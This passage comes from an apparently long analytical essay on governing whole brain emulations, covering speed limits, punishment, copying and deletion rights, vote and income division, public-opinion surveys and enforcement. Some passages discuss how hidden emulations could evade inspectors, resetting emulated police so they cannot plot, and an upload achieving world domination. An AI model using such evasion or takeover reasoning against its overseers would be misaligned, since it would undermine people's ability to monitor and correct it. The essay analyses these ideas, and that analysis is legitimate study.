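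If every emulated person ran at exactly biological speed, all these rules could stay as they are. This is an advantage, since legal periods appear in thousands of statutes and no single conversion rule suits them all. But a speed limit would secure only part of it, because people could still slow down or pause. A fraudster could pause for six years and then be safe from being sued, without experiencing the wait, and a prisoner could pause until the sentence ended. The law would have to stop the six-year clock during a pause, as some American states do while a defendant is out of the state, and require prisoners to run at a minimum speed.

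A country without a general speed limit could get some of the benefit by requiring emulated people to run at biological speed for particular purposes, such as a trial. For everything else, it would have to decide for each rule whose time to count.

### Sped-up sentences

A government might also use the difference between the two kinds of time to punish people. In *Enhanced punishment*, a blog post on how technology could make sentences more severe, Roache discussed uploading a criminal and running the upload a million times faster than normal. A thousand-year sentence would then take less than nine hours, and a few more hours would allow several centuries of rehabilitation. Roache was writing after a court had given life sentences to a couple who starved, beat and murdered a four-year-old boy. The minimum of thirty years in decent conditions seemed to her "almost laughably inadequate". She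 later said that she was not advocating these punishments, and she doubted that anybody would ever establish whether uploading transfers a person or merely copies them.

Roache observed that this would be much cheaper than keeping somebody alive in a real prison for 1,000 years. But if a subjective year costs the same at any speed, as Hanson argues, and computing costs $1 an hour at biological speed, the thousand years would still cost about $8.8 million.

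One commenter on the post replied that governments have never needed new technology to make punishment worse, since they already have whips and racks, and that civilised countries gave these up because inflicting that much suffering is wrong. Roache answered that there may be room to make the harshest sentences more unpleasant before they become inhumane. Even if so, a thousand years is far beyond that limit. The prisoner would serve about eight times the longest human life on record, while less than a working day passed for everyone they knew.

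Even with less extreme sentences, judges would have to separate two purposes that ordinary prison combines. Protecting the public from a dangerous person depends on how many calendar years they are confined. Punishing or reforming them depends on what they experience. For someone running at 100 times biological speed, five calendar years would mean 500 years of punishment, while five subjective years would protect the public for 18 days. A judge could set both the calendar time and the subjective time, for example by having the prisoner live five years at biological speed, or live two and spend the other three paused. Pausing would protect the public without making the prisoner suffer, but the prisoner would still miss part of their children's childhood.

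Any such sentence would give the prison control of the prisoner's speed, which is a strong reason for a legal maximum that binds the government too. In a 2013 talk, according to Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can interact properly with everybody else. Such a right would protect people from being sped up, as a speed limit does, and also from being slowed down to save money.

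### Copying, pausing, editing and deleting

Sandberg's 2014 article on the ethics of brain emulations discussed dangers no biological person faces. Anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter the people on it, or copy them without leaving a trace. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary from the article's publisher, includes the question of what happens if somebody "kills" one version of a person while others keep running.

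This is difficult, Sandberg told Live Science, because death is usually bad partly for ending somebody's experience and identity irreversibly, whereas an emulated person could be destroyed and then restored, losing only the memories formed since the last backup. Losing an hour might hardly matter, while losing ten years would resemble a serious brain injury. The law could grade the offence by how much subjective time the victim lost. It should still treat the offence as murder if nobody restores the victim, because a saved state that never runs is no use to anyone. By the same reasoning, the law should judge the deletion of one of two copies by how long they had lived apart, although people who think each copy is a separate person from the start would call every such deletion murder.

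In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that these dangers are not in themselves a reason against creating emulated people. He calls someone extremely vulnerable if they lack something they need, only one other person can provide it, and that person is free to withhold it. Small children are in roughly this position. An emulated adult might be in it for life and, unlike an airline passenger, would never have agreed to it.

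Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a person with a hidden device in their body. The device can change the person's character or kill them, and only a man called Balthasar will control it. Accepting the offer may be morally acceptable if everybody in Balthasar's world always acts justly, but it is wrong if they are all sadists. In the real world, the answer depends on whether anything would stop him from abusing the device, so Chomanski concludes that the main problem is designing institutions, not finding virtuous scientists.

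Chomanski is pessimistic about the obvious institutions. Licences for creating emulations could fall under the control of interest groups. Several studies have found that investigations by child protection services make no difference to children's well-being. Sandberg's proposals for privacy and ownership would rely on officials who are no more trustworthy than the operators. He prefers competition, in which emulated people would pay agencies to protect them and could switch agencies or countries if they were unhappy.

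Competition would help people who have money and can complain, but not somebody whose operator had paused them or a stolen copy whom no agency knew about. An operator could also let a customer leave and secretly keep a saved state. And if AI does most jobs more cheaply, many emulated people may have no income to spend on protection. Chomanski has a better idea for emulated animals, which cannot hire anyone. He would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Extending this to people would give data-centre employees a reason to report hidden copies. He admits that it would also give the people who sue a financial interest in abuse, and it would work only alongside public inspectors with a right to enter.

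Emulated people would need at least the following protections, whether or not they lived at biological speed in a human-like body:

- **Deletion.** Nobody may delete a person without their consent. If they cannot pay for computing, the operator must store them safely, and a public fund should pay for the storage.
- **Copying.** Copying someone without consent is a serious crime. The copy is an innocent person, so the authorities may not put things right by deleting it.
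- **Pausing and speed.** An operator who pauses or slows somebody must tell an outside body at once, and only a court may extend the pause.
- **Editing.** Consent must come before the edit, because an editor could make the person approve afterwards.
- **Privacy.** Reading somebody's thoughts requires a warrant, at the very least. Hanson suggests that a copy of a police officer could search private data and then end, revealing only whether it had found a crime. This would protect the suspect's privacy at the expense of the officer's copy.
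- **Leaving.** People may move to another operator, and inspectors must check that the old one has kept nothing.
- **Dying.** Linssen and Koene describe an emulated person who is suffering and asks the operator to end the emulation and destroy the backups. A right to die would have to include the backups, or somebody could start the person again.

A strict body requirement would make a few of these easier to enforce, since a thief or an operator would have to reach a computer inside somebody's head. A speed limit would mainly prevent operators from running people too fast.

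### A minimum standard of fidelity

An emulated person could have all these rights and still suffer from a badly made brain model. Linssen and Koene define "fidelity" as how closely the model's behaviour matches the original brain's. If software misses connections when it traces a brain, the emulated person could lose memories, as in amnesia. Simulating the brain in time steps that are too long can make neurons fire together when they should not. Better models cost more, so operators may sell cheap and expensive versions, and poor people might have to live with mental impairments that rich people could avoid. Linssen and Koene suggest that rules on minimum fidelity could be like human rights laws, and that operators should be liable for damage caused by a defective model.

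To enforce a minimum standard of fidelity, inspectors would need a way to measure it. Linssen and Koene propose many tests, from patterns of neural firing to memory, language, planning and the recall of personal events. The original person would have to take the behavioural tests before the scan. The emulation should match the original's scores, even the low ones, so an emulation of somebody with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. It should take the tests soon after it first wakes, before new experiences change the person. There is no agreed set of tests, and Linssen and Koene think even a comprehensive set would not be enough to establish fidelity.

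The law should decide whether an emulation is a person separately from how closely it matches the original. A poor score on a fidelity test might show that an emulation is too different from the original to inherit their property, but it would not show that the emulation lacks a mind. Sandberg expects that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to look after, and he is unsure whether researchers could store them and try again. If emulations had to pass a fidelity test to count as persons, the worst operators would escape punishment, because the people they had damaged most would have no rights.

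## What would their votes, income and social rank be?

Even if a court ruled that every emulated person is a person in law, copying would still create a problem for elections. Someone with one vote could make nine copies of themselves within a day, and all ten would come to vote remembering that they had registered.

### Dividing one vote among copies

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes one vote for each original person, however many copies are made. An emulated person inherits the original's vote if the scan destroys the brain, and shares it with the original if it does not. Dearnaley leaves open how copies should divide the vote. The simplest way is equally, which would give each of ten copies a tenth. If six of them supported a new dam and four opposed it, they would add 0.6 votes for it and 0.4 against.

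Nobody could then win an election by copying themselves. Even if the copies of one person in a town of 1,000 outnumbered all the other residents, together they would still have only one vote in 1,000.

But equal division would let a copy gain voting power by duplicating herself. Suppose one of the ten copies makes 90 more. If officials divide the vote equally among all 100, she and her duplicates control 91 per cent of it, and the other nine's combined share falls from 90 per cent to 9. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people share their own voting power with the duplicates they make, which would prevent this. The copy has only a tenth of a vote to share, so she and her 90 duplicates would each get 1/910 of a vote.

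The two rules also treat stolen copies differently. Under Dearnaley's, a thief who copied somebody would halve the victim's vote. Under Shulman and Bostrom's, the thief might have to share their own vote instead, if the law treats whoever makes a copy as its creator. But a company has no vote to share, so its copies would have no vote. Giving every stolen copy a full vote would be kinder, but parties could then stage thefts to copy their most loyal supporters. Bostrom and Shulman cite this kind of incentive as a reason to limit the political power of illegally made copies.

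Under Dearnaley's rule, all the copies of one original would share a single set of human rights and a single unit of moral worth, as well as a single vote. But a right not to be tortured can't be divided among ten copies the way a vote can. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If so, torturing ten copies is ten times as bad as torturing one. A law could therefore reasonably divide votes, and perhaps public money, but every copy would need full protection from harm.

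### A thousand years apart

In *After Alignment*, a published conversation, Dearnaley and Seth Herd, who also writes about AI alignment, disagree about whether copies should have to share a vote. Herd objects that two uploads who have lived a thousand years since they separated are clearly no longer the same person. Dearnaley replies that the rule is meant to discourage copying, and that people who dislike splitting their vote should not copy themselves. He concedes that the rule is only a partial solution, a "bandaid", and that better ones would be welcome.

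Herd is right that the copies would be different people, probably long before a thousand years had passed. Identical twins are different people from birth, and each gets a vote. Unlike twins, though, emulated people could copy themselves to swing a close election. That difference is enough to justify some penalty for copying, even if copies are separate people from the start, but a permanent penalty is harder to justify.

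A speed limit would make the rule easier to accept. Two copies running at 1,000 times biological speed could spend a thousand subjective years growing apart in one calendar year, while two at biological speed would have lived only four or five years apart by the next general election.

A society could also let each copy's share grow into a full vote over 18 calendar years. On its own, this would only postpone the problem, because somebody who made 1,000 copies now would have 1,000 votes in 18 years. If the law also allowed only two running copies per original, nobody could get more than two votes. More generally, Bostrom and Shulman write that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

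Herd also argues in the conversation that even if only biological humans could vote, whichever ideology produced the most voters would eventually control the future. Dearnaley answers that this works only if children agree with their parents, and Herd accepts the point. This is a good answer about children, but it doesn't apply to copies, because a copy starts out agreeing with the original about everything.

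### Voters who never die

Limits on speed, bodies and copies would not keep biological people in the majority indefinitely. A town where everybody lives to 80, with 100 births and 100 deaths each year, always has 8,000 biological residents. If technicians scan everyone at death and no emulated person ever dies, the town has 8,000 emulated residents after 80 years and 24,000 after 240. By then, the emulated residents have at least three quarters of the votes, although each runs at biological speed and nobody has made a second copy.

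*3. Uploading* warns of a society in which people stay biological only long enough to have children and then upload. Under one vote per original, uploads would soon govern that society. This might not matter much if everyone expected to become an emulated person, because the two groups would then be like workers and pensioners, who vote on each other's affairs without being enemies. It would matter more if only the richest tenth of the town could afford scanning. Emulated residents would then need 800 years to equal the biological ones in number, but all of them would have been rich.

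Equal votes would not give people equal influence either. During a six-week election campaign, a candidate at 1,000 times biological speed would have 115 subjective years to study the voters and draft replies to every opponent. A speed limit would address this advantage, even if it applied only during campaigns, but a rule about dividing votes would not.

### Why an equal income fails

Perhaps few emulated people could live on their wages, because copies would compete for the same jobs and AI might do those jobs more cheaply. Many would then depend on public money. A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, is a common proposal for an economy in which AI does most of the work. Shulman and Bostrom argue that it would break down if some recipients could multiply quickly and cheaply.

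Suppose a country has a million biological people and $20 billion a year to distribute, or $20,000 each. If every emulated person gets an equal payment, it is worth making another copy as long as the payment is larger than the cost of running one. Each new copy makes everybody's payment smaller, and copying stops only when the payment has fallen to that cost:

number of recipients = budget ÷ yearly cost of running one emulated person

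If computing costs $1 an hour, this happens at $8,760 a year, with about 2.3 million recipients. At one cent an hour, it happens at $88 a year, with 228 million. Biological people without other income would have starved long before then.

The calculation assumes that somebody is willing to keep copying themselves, but one willing person and their copies would be enough.

A government might instead spend the money wherever it bought the most time alive, which would be even worse for biological people. Under the original budget, a biological person gets about $55 a day. At one cent an hour, the same $55 would run an emulated person for seven and a half months. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy was scarce.

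Any universal safety net would eventually need limits on reproduction, since even ordinary humans could exhaust it if their population kept growing. Bostrom and Shulman point out that digital minds would make those limits necessary in the short run rather than the very long run.

### How each limit would change the cost of living

A $50,000 physical body would add about $6,500 a year to the cost of running an emulated person. The table shows how this would change the example.

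| Price of computing | Body | Yearly cost, and final payment | Recipients when copying stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 an hour | None | $8,760 | 2.3 million |
| $1 an hour | Physical | $15,260 | 1.3 million |
| One cent an hour | None | $88 | 228 million |
| One cent an hour | Physical | $6,590 | 3 million |

A strict body requirement would therefore protect the basic income better as computing became cheaper. It would also weaken emulated people's claim to priority, because with computing at one cent an hour, $55 would run a person with a physical body for only three days. But it would do both by making emulated people needlessly expensive to support. Most of the money would go to robot manufacturers, and biological people would still lose two thirds of their payment.

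A speed limit would not change the figures in the table, which already assume biological speed. Without one, a person running at 1,000 times biological speed would use up a $20,000 payment in about 20 hours of clock time, but would get the same 2.3 lived years as anybody else paying $1 per lived hour. Speed therefore matters to the budget only if the government pays people according to what they need or could use, because a very fast person could use millions of dollars a year.

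The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways in which digital minds might outweigh humans. Each digital mind might get more well-being out of resources than a human can, or there might be more digital minds than humans. The distinction helps in choosing a limit, because a speed limit restricts how much one individual can claim, while a limit on copies restricts how many individuals are making claims.

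If each original could have only one running instance, copying could not reduce the payment. The government could also protect its budget by paying one share per original, just as Dearnaley would give each original one vote. Ten copies splitting a share would get $2,000 each. If running a copy cost $1 an hour, that would cover 83 days a year, and for the rest of the year the copies would have to pause or earn the money to keep running. Neither rule would solve the problem of recipients who never die. If the budget stayed the same and everyone in the country were scanned at death, the payment would halve in 80 years.

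### Dividing the whole economy

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For someone who cares only about total well-being, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans would do well under it only if the economy had grown enormously.

If humans own everything today and their share falls to 0.01 per cent, the economy must grow 10,000-fold for that share to be worth as much as they own now. That takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 200 years at the present rate of one doubling about every 15 years. If an economy of emulated people doubled every month, as Hanson thinks it might, the same growth would take just over 13 months.

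Bostrom and Shulman later listed several minimum shares for humanity, from the strongest case to the weakest. Everybody should have at least a "fantastically good life". Each person should also have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if nobody else has a claim to them. The humans alive when the change comes should control a significant fraction of all wealth and natural resources, for example 10 per cent. Humans with 10 per cent would be no poorer after tenfold growth, which would take about 50 years at the present rate.

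An emulated person could fall on either side of such a division. Someone who runs at biological speed in a robot body, and needs a flat and somewhere to charge, gets about as much out of a dollar as a biological neighbour does. Someone who lives at 1,000 times that speed in a virtual mansion is much closer to a super-beneficiary. The limits would help determine which share emulated people lived on. Whether the limits left them worse off would depend on how many others lived on each share, since 99.99 per cent of the economy might not go far among trillions of digital minds.

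The arrangement would also need to last after humans had become a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it, and compare this to the support societies already give to the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it is acceptable to design minds to agree. Emulated people would already have their own opinions, so humans would have to persuade them to support the arrangement.

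### Rank by speed

In Hanson's unregulated society, speed would mark high status. Fast people would have longer to prepare for an argument or a negotiation, so they would usually win. They would also get rich by running large projects, because one fast mind can coordinate many parts of a job better than a committee of slow ones. Hanson suggests that one very fast person might fill the top thousand management posts in a large organisation. At 1,000 times biological speed, this person would have a subjective day for each post every calendar day.

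Slower workers would temporarily speed up to meet the boss. A one-hour meeting at 1,000 times biological speed takes 3.6 seconds of clock time, so they would hardly be away from their desks. Hanson expects that these workers might have to let the boss inspect their emotions directly through the hardware, while the boss's own feelings stayed hidden. Biological workers could not speed up, so they could never attend the meetings where decisions were made. This would shut them out of management even if they were excellent at their jobs.

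Very fast political leaders might be more dangerous than very fast managers. In their conversation, Dearnaley and Herd disagree about what absolute power does to people. Dearnaley thinks an average person would govern fairly benevolently for about a decade and then gradually get worse. He would be very pessimistic about anyone after 20 or 30 years. Herd thinks pursuing power corrupts people more than having it, and that a person chosen at random would probably rule well.

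If Dearnaley is right and the corruption follows subjective time, a leader running at 1,000 times biological speed would experience about 11 years of power in four days and 30 years in 11 days. But some corrupting influences, such as flattery from people around the leader, would arrive more slowly if those people ran at ordinary speed. Term limits could be set in both subjective and calendar time, with the term ending when either limit was reached.

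A speed limit would abolish rank based on speed, but emulated people might still be at the top of society for other reasons. Running one emulated person is currently estimated to cost at least $20,000 an hour, or about $175 million a year, so the first would be extremely rich or have extremely rich sponsors. They could also save for longer than anyone else. Money that earns 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and no inheritance tax would be due unless the owner died. The limits on speed, bodies and copies would not affect this.

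### Neighbours, minority or barred class

Under the limits, emulated people might be ordinary neighbours, a tolerated minority or a class barred from most of society, depending mainly on the rules that came with the limits. The combinations in the table are inferences, and nobody has proposed them.

| | Ordinary neighbours | Tolerated minority | Barred class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to biological speed, with exceptions that anyone qualified can apply for | Up to biological speed, with no exceptions | Whatever speed the operator chooses, up to the limit |
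| Body | Virtual or physical, as they prefer | Physical whenever they are in public | Whatever the employer provides |
| Copies and votes | One running instance with a full vote | Several instances sharing one vote | Copies at the owner's discretion, and no vote |
| Public money | The same payment as everyone else | One share per original | None |
| Work | Any job | Any job except public office | Jobs that the government assigns |
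| Privacy | The same as everyone else's | Regular checks of speed and location | Inspectors may read their thoughts |

Emulated people in the left-hand column could work beside biological colleagues for years and talk with them over lunch without anybody waiting. Many of those colleagues would probably stop thinking about what the emulated people were made of. People in the middle column would be more like foreign workers on visas, who may live comfortably but depend on laws that other people mostly make. Conditions in the right-hand column are close to slavery, even though the people there obey the same speed limit.

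The vote matters more than anything else in the table because people who can vote have some chance of changing the other rules. At one point in their conversation, Herd sees no better way to stop humans from eventually being eliminated than to let only "baseline" humans vote and hope they choose good lives for everyone else. Herd later says that denying votes to well-behaved uploads is not an ideal solution. It would be a poor one, because women and enslaved people long had to rely on voters' goodwill, which did not serve them well.

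Some of Dearnaley's proposed controls, including the loss of mental privacy and compulsory changes to a person's character, could also push emulated people to the right of the table. These controls are much easier to defend as conditions for running fast or making copies than as conditions for existing. The limits would protect emulated people if living at biological speed in a single instance exempted them from such controls, but would bring them no benefit if the controls applied anyway.

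### What the public thinks

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, surveyed 1,099 American adults for the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, and weighted the answers to match the census. They asked whether respondents supported using future technology to upload human minds into computers. In another question, they presented the arguments that uploaded people might use fewer resources, escape disease and be more intelligent, or that they might no longer be truly human and neglect the real world. The researchers found general opposition to uploading and strong support for banning the development of "AI-enhanced humans".

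People can oppose a technology and still accept the people it creates. Many who disapproved of in vitro fertilisation did not think the resulting children should have fewer rights. The survey offers a little evidence that emulated people might be treated similarly. About half the respondents agreed that if a language model developed the capacity to suffer, people would have to respect its personhood. The survey belongs to a larger series, with 3,500 responses in 2021 and 2023, in which 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI deserves respect but only 38 per cent supported legal rights for it.

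These answers are only a rough guide to attitudes towards emulated people. Pauketat and colleagues defined robots and AIs broadly enough to include "virtual copies of human brains", but most respondents were probably picturing a chatbot or a robot. They might respond differently to an emulation of a dead friend who remembered their last holiday together. The researchers also found that people who were more worried about AI tended to show less moral concern for it. If that pattern holds for emulated people, warnings about their dangers could make the public less willing to treat them well.

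In 2018 Michael Laakasuo and colleagues in Finland reported four studies of who dislikes uploading and why. About 950 participants read a story about a scientist who transfers his mind into a computer. Those who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who valued moral purity, condemned him more strongly. Those who knew a lot of science fiction were more approving. This suggests that some of the opposition comes from a feeling that uploading is unnatural. A speed limit would not remove that feeling, though a familiar-looking body might help a little.

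Later research linked approval of uploading to Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own benefit. If such people were the most eager to volunteer, the first emulated people might be less trustworthy than average, which would strengthen Dearnaley's case for restraints. But people who approve of uploading in a questionnaire might not agree to have their brains sliced, and many volunteers would be dying people who simply wanted to live.

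### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* reports forecasts made in February and March 2025 by 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. The median expert put the chance that a brain simulation could in principle have experiences at 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a machine-learning system. But the experts gave brain simulation only a 15 per cent chance of producing the first digital mind, compared with 50 per cent for machine learning.

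The experts also forecast public opinion ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. About 50 of them answered these questions.

| Forecast for ten years after the first digital mind | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Share who think digital minds should have basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Share who think they should also have civil rights, such as owning themselves | 30% |
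| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |

Only a tenth of those who answered the question about civil rights expected most citizens to support those rights. The survey probably attracted people who already thought digital minds were important, so its forecasts of public sympathy might be too high.

The experts had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, so the forecasts do not apply directly to emulated people. Emulated people would have some advantages in winning support. They would have families and old friends who could vote, and they could describe what they had lost in terms any human would understand. Arriving after AI systems might also help them if those systems had made the public used to digital minds, or hurt them if the systems had made people afraid.

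Some experts thought the public might treat digital minds without a physical form as mere tools. This is a practical reason to offer emulated people bodies, though not to force bodies on them. Other experts noted that protection from harm has often come before civil rights. In a society like the one these experts forecast, emulated people would probably be a tolerated minority at first, safe from the worst abuse but without an equal say in the laws.

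## Could the limits be enforced, and what could replace them?

A speed limit would achieve little if an operator could secretly run an emulated person at 1,000 times biological speed. To enforce it, officials would have to find the computers that run emulated people, measure each person's speed, count the running instances and inspect privately owned machines.

### Finding the computers and measuring the speed

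Running one emulated person on current hardware would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw 7 to 28 megawatts, so officials could start their search with electricity companies' records. But Hanson's seven-millimetre people would need only about 16 watts each, roughly as much as a bright LED bulb. A limit would therefore be easiest to enforce in the early years, when hardly anybody could afford to break it, and would get harder to enforce as computers became smaller and cheaper.

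The operator of even a large data centre could hide an emulated person among the centre's other work, because an electricity meter, which shows how much a building computes, can't show what the computation is for. Saved states are even easier to hide. Hanson's figure of 10^15 bits for a brain is 125 terabytes, which fits on five large hard drives. A register could list the machines allowed to run people and the person on each, but it could never reliably list every saved state.

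Once inspectors have found the right machine, they can measure the speed ratio by counting the model's steps. If each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of subjective time, a person at biological speed goes through 10,000 steps per second. Inspectors would also have to check how much subjective time each step covers, or an operator could double somebody's speed by making each step twice as long. Interviewing the person would not help much, since a fast person can wait before answering.

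A more reliable method is to build the limit into the hardware. The European Union requires heavy lorries to have devices that stop them going much faster than 90 kilometres per hour. A tamper-resistant chip could hold back each step of the model until a tenth of a millisecond had passed since the last one, as measured by the chip's own clock. Inspectors would then need to check only the chip, though they would still have to look for people running on machines without one.

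The law would also have to set the period over which it averages speed. Somebody who runs at 1,000 times biological speed for one hour and then pauses for six weeks averages about biological speed, but has had six weeks to plan while everyone else had an hour. The period should therefore be a minute at most.

Slow detection is just as dangerous. An offender running at 1,000 times biological speed could gain up to 83 subjective years between monthly inspections. With daily inspections the figure is 2.7 years, and with an automatic cut-off after one second it is 17 minutes. Human inspectors could check the equipment, but enforcement would have to be automatic.

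### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including private computers. Otherwise someone could create, imprison or murder a person inside a machine without anyone outside knowing. They say such people would need protection similar to that provided by child protective services.

Searching an emulated person's computer could expose every memory they have. Hanson would send in a copy of a police officer. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest a digital inspector with full access that reports only whether a crime is taking place and then forgets the search. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked.

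Such an inspector would solve two problems that *Exploring Relevance of Data Privacy Enhancing Tech for AI Gov Use Cases* describes: whoever receives information can usually pass it on, and useful information often comes bundled with things the owner would rather keep private. A driving licence, for example, proves that someone is old enough to enter a bar but also reveals their height and eye colour. An inspector that gives a one-word answer and forgets the rest reveals much less.

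Hanson's blog post *Bits Of Secrets* works out some of the difficulties with having copies of two people talk in a sealed box and then erasing them. Only a yes or a no comes out of the box, but outsiders can infer more if they see how long the conversation took or which sources the copies consulted, so Hanson would run every box for the same length of time and hide its use of sources. One copy might also threaten the other to get the answer it wanted, so he would add a judge who could declare the result void.

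Parts of this already exist. *Auditor in a box* describes a sealed processing environment in which two parties agree on a program, send it private data and receive only the agreed outputs. The hardware can prove which program ran, but it works equally well whatever the program is for, so a government could just as easily use the inspector to find out whether somebody was planning a strike.

This is the strongest part of the privacy objection, because an inspector that forgets what it saw protects people from gossip and blackmail but not from a government that asks it the wrong questions. Bostrom and Shulman themselves mention that laws on gambling, prostitution and drugs might eventually apply to what happens inside computers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontiers Workshop Report 1* (2026) observes that engineering choices already determine whether an AI assistant reports on its user.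 Likewise, whoever can update the inspector's software might have more power over emulated people than the legislature does.

Mistakes would be hard to correct too. Suppose that 100 out of a million emulated people are breaking the speed limit, and that the inspector wrongly accuses one innocent person in 1,000. It would accuse about 1,000 innocent people along with the 100 guilty ones. A court would want to see the evidence, which the inspector has forgotten, so somebody would have to search all 1,100 minds again and keep a record. More copies of the same inspector would not help much, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

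The inspector may also deserve moral consideration. Bradley and Saad warn that unaligned AI systems might threaten humanity and that people might mistreat AI systems that deserve moral consideration. Both dangers could arise with an inspector that can read minds and is erased after every search.

Enforcing a speed limit requires much less than this. An official can read a step counter, which shows how fast somebody is thinking without revealing what they are thinking about. Encrypted programs are harder to check because the official can't tell whether they contain a person at all, and Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. A program can run while it stays encrypted, but current methods slow it down by a factor of thousands or more. If the factor were 10,000, a machine that could otherwise run somebody at 1,000 times biological speed would run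 them at only a tenth of biological speed. So for now, an operator couldn't hide a person this way and also run them fast.

### Who could police a fast person?

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that restraining enhanced emulated people would require an aligned AI legal system at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest of them. Emulated people who kept to biological speed, with one running instance each and no enhancements, would not need such a system. They could plan a burglary no faster than anyone else, and a detective could investigate it at the usual pace. This is an advantage of the limits, because nobody yet knows how to build an AI that could safely hold so much power.

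The limits themselves are harder to police. Dearnaley points out that police in most places solve very few crimes other than murder. A town can tolerate unsolved burglaries, but a single person who secretly ran at 1,000 times biological speed for a month might do enormous harm. Ordinary police would be adequate only for people who obeyed the speed limit.

Shulman suspected that regulations on emulated people would be difficult to enforce without emulated police officers. If those officers ran fast, they would be what the law was meant to prevent. Resetting them to a tested saved state after each short shift would give them little time to plot, but it would also make them loyal to a bad government. AI police now look more likely because AI is far ahead of emulation, but they would have to be trustworthy. Automatic limits in the hardware would at least reduce the number of offenders either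 kind of police had to catch.

### Countries that refuse

A country that enforced the limits perfectly would still have to deal with countries that had none. Suppose two countries' economies start out equal, and one doubles every month, as Hanson expects, while restrictions slow the other to a doubling every two months. After a year, the slower economy is 64 times its original size and the faster one is 4,096 times. Shulman expects the slower country would then abandon its rules or come under the influence of the faster one, perhaps by force.

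A speed limit alone would probably slow a country's growth, though nobody can say by how much. The country could still run more copies, which might make up for much of the lost speed. But in Hanson's forecast the economy doubles every month, and a typical worker lives about 83 subjective years in that time. At biological speed, workers would have one month to learn new jobs and redesign factories for an economy twice the size, and extra copies could not do all of that for them. At present, countries have little incentive to break a shared limit, since one that wanted quick growth would get far more from AI for the same money.

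Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) concludes that, under certain conditions, the only remedy for this kind of competition would be a global policy that changed which ways of living succeed. Hanson thought that selection among copies would remove comforts that did not pay for themselves, and Bostrom fears that these might include conversation, art, play and perhaps even consciousness. People who kept them would gradually be outcompeted by those who did not, as would a country that protected them by its rivals.

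A global policy could exist without a world government. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *What is a Singleton?* gives several examples besides a world government, including a friendly superintelligent machine, an upload who achieves world domination and a moral code whose followers favour one another. They would be very different to live under, but each could stop one country from undercutting the rest.

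Shulman describes how two hostile states might enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies of emulated people to joint inspection teams, which would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. Any member could raise the alarm independently. The teams' messages would be public and too short to hide a code, and the teams would regularly be reset to saved versions, so neither side could use them to collect military secrets. The method depends on both states admitting the inspectors everywhere, and the inspectors would not find a data centre that nobody had told them about.

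The same methods that could protect a liberal constitution could also make totalitarian rule permanent. Shulman notes that a government could have one loyal copy watching each resident, whereas the East German secret police had about one full-time officer for every 180 people.

This is a lot to accept for the sake of a speed limit, and it may not be necessary. Bostrom's argument concerns selection over the very long term, which only a lasting arrangement could control. A twenty-year treaty limiting speeds would have to cover only the countries able to build the computers, and those computers would still be large enough to find. If Hanson is right that most emulated people would live in a few enormous cities, such a treaty would be easier, because only a few nations would matter. But Caplan doubts this forecast in *Hanson's Predictions*, partly because virtual people would have fewer social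 reasons to live close together.

### Hanson's case against delay and segregation

In 1994 Hanson gave three reasons for accepting uploads instead of banning, delaying or isolating them. He was arguing against bans on uploading and copying, so his reasons apply only partly to a speed limit.

Hanson's first reason was that people would evade bans. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would develop uploading anyway, and even with them, people might upload and copy themselves in secret. Bans on other technologies have had mixed results. Dozens of countries forbid human reproductive cloning, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby, but the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited babies in 2018 despite an official ban. Neither technology is nearly as profitable as a worker who can be copied, so Hanson's prediction is more convincing for emulation once it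 becomes cheap. A speed limit that some people evade could still help keep most people's lives at the same pace, but it wouldn't help stop one dangerous person.

He also argued that a delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal, because computers would keep improving while politicians held uploading back. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years. After a 20-year delay, a budget that would once have run one person at biological speed could run about a thousand. Copies of the first few people scanned could then fill most jobs before anybody else had a chance. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, likewise expects an extremely rapid population explosion if computing is abundant when emulation arrives.

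This argument holds if only hardware improves during the delay, but governments could also use those 20 years to write laws, test safeguards and make scanning affordable. In his debate with Hanson, Hughes favoured strong action to slow the transition, which he thought would otherwise be dangerous and undemocratic. A speed limit need not delay emulation, and it could let people get used to emulated neighbours while there were few of them. The sudden change would come if a government abolished the limit overnight when computers capable of 1,000 times biological speed already existed, so raising the limit in stages would be safer.

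Finally, Hanson argued that integration discourages violence between groups. Short people could in theory kill all the tall people tonight, but some of their best friends are tall, and they might wonder whether another group, such as blond people, would be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between masters and slaves. Hanson therefore advised against banishing uploads to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

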